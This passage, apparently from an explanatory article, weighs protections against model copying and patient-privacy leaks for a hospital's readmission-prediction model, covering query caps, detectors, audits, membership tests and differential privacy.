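To detect copiers, a provider has to collect information about everyone who uses its model. Anthropic says the details attached to requests let it trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. A provider that can do this can trace its other customers the same way. In the hospital's case, the logs also contain the medical details of the clinics' patients.

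The cryptographic protocols that hide queries from the server would protect those patients, but a hospital that cannot read the queries cannot screen their content either. It could still count them. The MMD detector offers a partial compromise, because it needs only the numbers calculated from each query and the hospital could delete the original text. (Numbers calculated from a patient's details may still be personal data.)

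Deleting the text makes the clinics' patients safer, but it can make the hospital's own patients harder to protect, because an assessor needs the logged queries to test what a copy reveals about the hospital's patients. Those queries would be gone if the hospital deleted them after a month and discovered the copy after six. The hospital could reasonably keep counts for years and full queries for a few months, and preserve the queries of any account that comes under suspicion.

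#### Secrecy and outside audit

Auditors, like copiers, need many queries. If a lending model had a cap of 100 queries a day, an audit that tested 1,000 applicants from each of two groups would take 20 days. An audit precise to within a percentage point would take about 340 days.

Altered answers are worse for an audit than slow ones. If a detector wrongly flags the auditor as someone copying the model, the auditor will measure the fairness of answers that no borrower ever gets, even though nobody at the lender meant to cheat. Withholding probabilities also makes outside checks harder, because it leaves an author with less evidence of whether a language model was trained on her books.

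The owner can give approved auditors a separate account with no query cap, full probabilities and unaltered answers. But this makes it easier for the owner to cheat on the audit, so a regulator should also send some queries through ordinary accounts and compare the answers.

#### Memorisation and copying

Reducing overfitting can make a model easier to copy, so the hospital should measure the tradeoff by copying its own model before and after retraining. Suppose that before retraining, a membership test flags 60 of 1,000 patients at a 1% false-positive rate, and a copy made with 20,000 queries agrees with the original 85% of the time. After retraining, the test flags 12 patients and the copy agrees 91% of the time. The model is now somewhat easier to copy, but nearly all of the detectable exposure is gone, since the test would flag about 10 patients by chance.

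The patients should come first here. Once an insurer learns that a woman was treated on a psychiatric ward, nobody can undo the disclosure, but the hospital can recover lost sales through a contract or a court.

### Which protections help whom

| Protection | Model owner | People in the training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or rounded scores | Slows copying | Hides weaker traces | Customers get less useful answers |
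| Query limits | Helps if copying takes many queries | Slows direct attacks | Busy customers and auditors have to wait |
| Identity checks | Makes limits and contracts enforceable | Deters anonymous attacks | More personal data to guard |
| Altered answers | Small and inconsistent benefit | No demonstrated benefit | Wrong or worse answers |
| Traffic detection | Helps against unusual queries | Helps if it also looks for attacks on individuals | Monitoring of all users |
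| Honeypot | Helps against copiers who follow its leads | None | Irrelevant additions for users flagged by mistake |
| Hidden reasoning | Makes answers less useful for training | Little | Harder to supervise and audit |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | May help to prove copying later | None directly | Some reduce accuracy |
| Less overfitting | May make copying easier | Reduces membership leaks | Retraining |
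| Differential privacy | Little | Limits every attack on a record, if ε is small | Often some accuracy |

Only the protections in the last two rows change what the model contains, so only they still work after someone copies it.

### What the hospital should do first

**If patients are the main concern,** the hospital should work on the model before the interface. It should test how much the original model reveals about individual patients, including those with rare histories. If the test finds a leak, the hospital should retrain the model with less overfitting or with differential privacy, setting the privacy guarantee per patient, and test again.

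The hospital should also ask whether it needs a neural network. If the four-parameter formula predicts readmissions nearly as well, switching to it would remove practically all the risk to the people in the training data. Any customer could then copy the model with four queries, but a hospital that puts patients first should accept that.

The next protections are rounded probabilities, a cap based on each clinic's discharges, and a check on who the customers are. The customer check also helps people outside the training data, because it lets the hospital refuse insurers and employers. A honeypot or altered answers would not help any of these people.

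**If revenue is the main concern,** the hospital should first copy its own model to find out how many queries a good copy takes. At a fixed price per query, and leaving aside staff time and legal risk, a clinic saves money by copying the model if it would otherwise have bought more predictions than it needed to build the copy. Raising the price doesn't change this break-even point, because building the copy and buying predictions become more expensive in the same proportion.

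If copying a network takes 20,000 queries, a clinic with 2,000 discharges a year would need ten years to recover the cost, and by then the model would be out of date. Such a clinic has little reason to copy unless it plans to sell predictions, as the one in the example did. The hospital should therefore compare each customer's number of queries with its number of discharges and question any large excess. It should also forbid customers to train models on the answers they receive. After that, it can add a batch detector calibrated on its own traffic.

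Copying the four-parameter formula saves the clinic money from the fifth patient on. No cap, detector or rounding rule will do much to change that, so the hospital should stop relying on the formula's secrecy for its income. It can charge an annual fee for what a copy lacks, such as yearly updates, checks against new patients' outcomes, and someone to call when a prediction looks wrong.
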